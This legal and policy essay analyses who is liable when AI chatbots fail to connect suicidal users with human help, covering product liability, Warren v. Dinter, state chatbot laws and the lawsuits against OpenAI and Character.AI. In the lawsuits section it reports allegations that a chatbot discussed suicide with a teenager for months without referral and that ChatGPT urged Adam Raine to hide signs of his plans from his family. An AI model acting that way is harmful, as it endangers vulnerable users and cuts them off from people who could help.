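Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product sue its manufacturer and, under strict liability, they don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A product may be defective because of its design or because it lacks an adequate warning. In many states, a plaintiff who claims the design is defective has to identify a reasonable alternative design. McGuireWoods notes that the Shamblin complaint lists crisis escalation as an alternative, which makes the missing handoff part of the alleged defect.

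This theory faces two legal objections. The first is that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech, so product liability rules don't apply to it. The second is that suicide is the person's own act and breaks the chain of causation. Courts have often accepted the second argument, though with many exceptions.

Even without those objections, causation is hard to prove when the complaint is about a missing referral. The family usually has to show that the referral would, more likely than not, have prevented the death. If 18% of people who see a crisis number reach a counsellor, as in the earlier illustration, and the conversation saves half of those who would otherwise have died, then showing the number would prevent 9% of the deaths. A live transfer that connected 90% would prevent 45%, which is still below the 50% the family has to exceed.

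A family could have a much stronger case than average if a transcript shows the user begging to speak to a person. Some states also compensate patients for a lost chance of survival, but mostly in malpractice suits. Still, the arithmetic suggests that the less likely a handoff was to help, the harder it is to hold a company responsible for omitting it.

The European Union is making such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers medically recognised damage to mental health. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the claimant shows it is likely.

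Under the directive, a court asks whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, given how they can be expected to use it. The directive doesn't require a referral or a transfer. It also doesn't cover information as such, so companies may argue that a harmful reply is information and not a faulty product. That argument would be weaker for a transfer button that led to a closed phone line, because that looks much more like an ordinary malfunction.

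### Clinicians who have never seen the patient

Health services have clearer duties because they have patients and employ people to treat them. An on-call clinician's duty to a patient she knows only from a page is less clear. In many states, a doctor can be liable for malpractice only if she had a doctor–patient relationship with the person harmed. The Minnesota Supreme Court held in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019) that a malpractice claim does not require this relationship.

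Susan Warren, who was 54, went to a clinic in Hibbing, Minnesota, with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Tests showed a very high white blood cell count. The nurse practitioner who saw her suspected an infection that needed hospital treatment but could not admit her, so she phoned the local hospital, which randomly assigned the call to Richard Dinter, one of three hospital doctors on call. In a conversation of about ten minutes, Dinter attributed the results to diabetes and, by the nurse practitioner's account, said that Warren did not need to be admitted. The nurse practitioner then consulted a doctor at her own clinic, who agreed that diabetes could explain the results, and she sent Warren home. Three days later, Warren's son found her dead from sepsis.

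The lower courts dismissed the son's case because Dinter had never been Warren's doctor. They worried that doctors would refuse to take such calls if they could be sued over them, as the American Medical Association's *More physicians being sued by patients they’ve never treated* explains. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, reasoning that Dinter could have foreseen that the nurse and her patient would rely on his decision, and that he was acting as the hospital's gatekeeper. The court distinguished this from a "curbside consultation", in which one doctor casually asks another for an opinion, and did not change the law on those. It left the question of whether Dinter had been negligent for trial.

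An on-call physician who accepts a page from a clinic's assistant is in a similar position to Dinter. The case is hers under the rota, she decides what happens next, and the patient has no other quick way to reach a doctor. She would probably owe the patient a duty even in states with stricter tests for one, because the clinic already treats the patient and she is acting for the clinic. If a friend shows a psychiatrist a worrying chat at a party and asks for his opinion, that is closer to a curbside consultation.

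Courts disagree about whether being on call is enough alone to create a duty of care. A physician who never acknowledges a page may therefore have a better defence than one who answers it and makes a mistake, which gives physicians a reason not to answer. A clinic can correct this by requiring physicians, in their contracts, to respond to pages. The clinic may itself be liable if it has no backup.

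*Warren* also shows the value of a written page. Dinter and the nurse disagreed about when they had spoken, which test results she had told him about, and whether she had asked him to admit Warren or only asked for his opinion on admission. A page with a time, the source of each fact and an explicit request would settle most of these disagreements. It could also hurt the clinic in court, but only by showing what had happened. For example, a line such as "fainting: not asked" is evidence that nobody asked.

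### When a clinician approves the AI's advice

A clinician who approves an AI's message is in much the same legal position as one who wrote it. Having followed the software's suggestion is a poor defence when her job was to judge it. Her employer is normally also liable for her negligence, and may be separately at fault for how it organised the work. The AI's maker may face a product liability claim. One party's mistake doesn't automatically excuse another's, as the Minnesota court said of successive doctors in *Warren*.

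How much each party pays depends on state law and on the contracts. Suppose a jury awards $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the reviewing physician, 30% to the health service and 20% to the AI company. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the AI company owes $200,000. But if its contract requires the health service to reimburse it for such claims, the AI company ends up paying nothing.

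The company may also have a defence that shifts responsibility to the reviewer. Drug makers can often meet their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor instead, on the theory that the doctor will pass on what matters. An AI company could similarly argue that it warned the clinic that its model makes mistakes, and that the clinic's physicians agreed to catch them.

Critics argue that this treats the reviewer unfairly. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a "moral crumple zone" when he or she takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers. A physician who reviews AI notes didn't choose the model, set its thresholds or decide how many notes she would get. In the g-AMIE trial, physicians' edits to the AI's messages rarely improved the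 diagnosis and often made it worse, so a reviewer may be answerable for errors she has little chance of correcting. A licensing board can also suspend the physician, but it has no power over the AI company.

A reviewer has some control because she can refuse to sign, call the patient or send the patient to a hospital. Her employer or its insurer usually pays the damages.

How much responsibility a reviewing physician should bear depends on her working conditions. It is fair to hold her responsible for what she approves if she has ten minutes for each case, the full transcript and a phone. If the service expects her to clear 40 notes an hour, she has 90 seconds for each, and most of the responsibility should fall on whoever set that pace. A court could reach this result under ordinary negligence law, but only if the plaintiff's lawyer asks for the staffing records as well as the chart.

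### What the statutes require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the most detailed of the early state laws. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or a business's operations, which may include many clinics' assistants.

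Whether the act covers ChatGPT is debatable. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasted products that companies market as companions, such as Replika, with general-use models such as ChatGPT. But the act's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and its exemptions don't include general-purpose assistants.

A company may not let its companion chatbot talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the company must publish the protocol's details. From July 2027, it must also report each year how many of these notices it issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. The act leaves other legal duties in place, so a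 company that displayed the notice can still face a product liability claim.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a continuing human relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. Operators must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including by referring the user to a crisis service. "Address" could mean more than showing a phone number, but the referral is the only step the law specifies. Users can't sue under the law, but the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

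Washington and Oregon were among the states that passed chatbot laws in 2026. Both require companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol built around referral.

Illinois took a different approach in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which reserves therapy for licensed professionals. These professionals may use AI for administrative and supporting work, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapy with clients. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy.

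| Law | Referral to a crisis service | Live connection | Human professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Required | Not required | Not required |
| New York's companion law | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Washington's and Oregon's 2026 laws | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois's therapy law | Not required | Not required | Required for therapy |

Illinois is the only one of these states that requires a human, but its law regulates who may provide therapy and doesn't specify what should happen when a suicidal person writes to a chatbot that isn't allowed to treat them. A company could comply by telling the man at 3 a.m. that it can't discuss his mental health. Earlier evidence suggests that some users would feel abandoned by this, so a ban on AI therapy needs to come with a duty to connect people to someone else.

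At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression would normally need the agency's authorisation, while one that offers general wellness advice usually doesn't. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for mental health when its advisers discussed the subject in November 2025. Because regulation depends on intended use, the FDA may closely examine the crisis plan of a prescription app with a few thousand patients, but not that of a general assistant that far more suicidal people write to.

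### Where the lawsuits stand

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent case. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. Zuromski and colleagues write that a chatbot had discussed suicide with him for months without encouraging him to speak to professionals or his family. In a preliminary ruling, the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case ended without a finding on whether the app caused the boy's death.

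Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents allege that OpenAI's systems tracked his decline and never stopped it. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the suit, these systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that ChatGPT sometimes gave him crisis resources but often did not. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep the sign hidden. If that is accurate, the assistant failed to refer him and also discouraged him from alerting his family.

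The complaint traces this to changes in ChatGPT's instructions. It alleges that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm, that in May 2024 OpenAI told it to make users feel heard and never to end the conversation, and that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and said in its formal answer that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

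Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can give someone a hotline number a hundred times and still talk him out of telling his mother. The case may test whether another referral is a reasonable response after the user has ignored many earlier ones.

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that his parents' suit asks the court to make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide. ChatGPT should refuse to discuss methods, but it would be safer to require it to continue the conversation until someone else takes over.

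In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court coordinated the Raine and Shamblin suits with ten others, over the objection of Raine's father, and paused them all until a trial judge was assigned (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By 1 December, the coordinated suits numbered 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported the same day that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

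State governments mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, say the primary charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe. The allegations they report that are closest to a missing handoff are that ChatGPT failed to discourage suicide and violence, and that it gave dangerous medical advice. The states also allege that users can easily get around some of its safeguards.

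OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). California's attorney general then sued in November, calling the company a public nuisance and accusing it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). These suits are recent, and their claims are still allegations.

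A deception claim could affect handoffs indirectly. If a company advertises that its assistant connects people in crisis with help, a state could compare the advertising with how many people got through. The company can protect itself by making the feature work or, more cheaply, by promising less.

### What the rules reward

SB 243 gives companies a strong reason to display a crisis number but very little reason to check whether anyone answered. Suppose one company issues 10 million notices a year and 1% lead to a conversation with a counsellor, while another issues 1 million and half do. The second has connected 500,000 people and the first 100,000, but California's public data would show only that the first issued ten times as many notices.

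The act also encourages unnecessary notices, because an extra one costs nearly nothing while a missing one could cost $1,000 or much more. The cheapest policy is therefore to show a notice at the slightest hint of distress. This does little direct harm, but people could learn to ignore the notices.

An earlier version of the bill would have provided more useful data. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and to submit to regular independent audits. Dividing referrals by detections would show roughly what share of detected crises led to a referral. However, a company could improve that share by detecting fewer crises, which is one reason the audits mattered.

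A better report would include how many people the assistant flagged, how many it offered a connection, how many accepted, how many reached a counsellor and how long they waited. Only the crisis lines know who got through, and many callers want to stay anonymous, so a company could put a random code in each link and receive only a monthly total of the codes that led to a conversation. Regulators would need all the figures, because a company could raise its connection rate by offering transfers only to the users most likely to accept.

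Court decisions could eventually create stronger incentives than the statutes. Companies will have little legal reason to build anything better if juries accept that repeatedly giving a crisis line's number was enough, but the number will look inadequate if a jury decides that live transfer was a reasonable alternative design. For now, a banner satisfies a clear statutory duty, while a failed transfer might increase a company's uncertain liability, so many company lawyers will prefer the banner.

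A legislature could change this by protecting companies from section 323 claims over transfers that fail despite reasonable care. To qualify, a company would have to check whether a person had answered, tell the user if nobody had, and keep trying other options. The protection would not cover false statements such as the one alleged in *Shamblin*. A company might follow these steps and stop improving, so the standard would have to rise as crisis lines and AI companies learned how to connect more people.

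Clinics have a different bad incentive, because malpractice law punishes a missed heart attack far more than a needless trip to hospital. A clinic may therefore set its assistant to send nearly everyone to the emergency department. Like the banner, this protects the organisation and leaves the patient to arrange the next step, but the patient is also billed for the visit.
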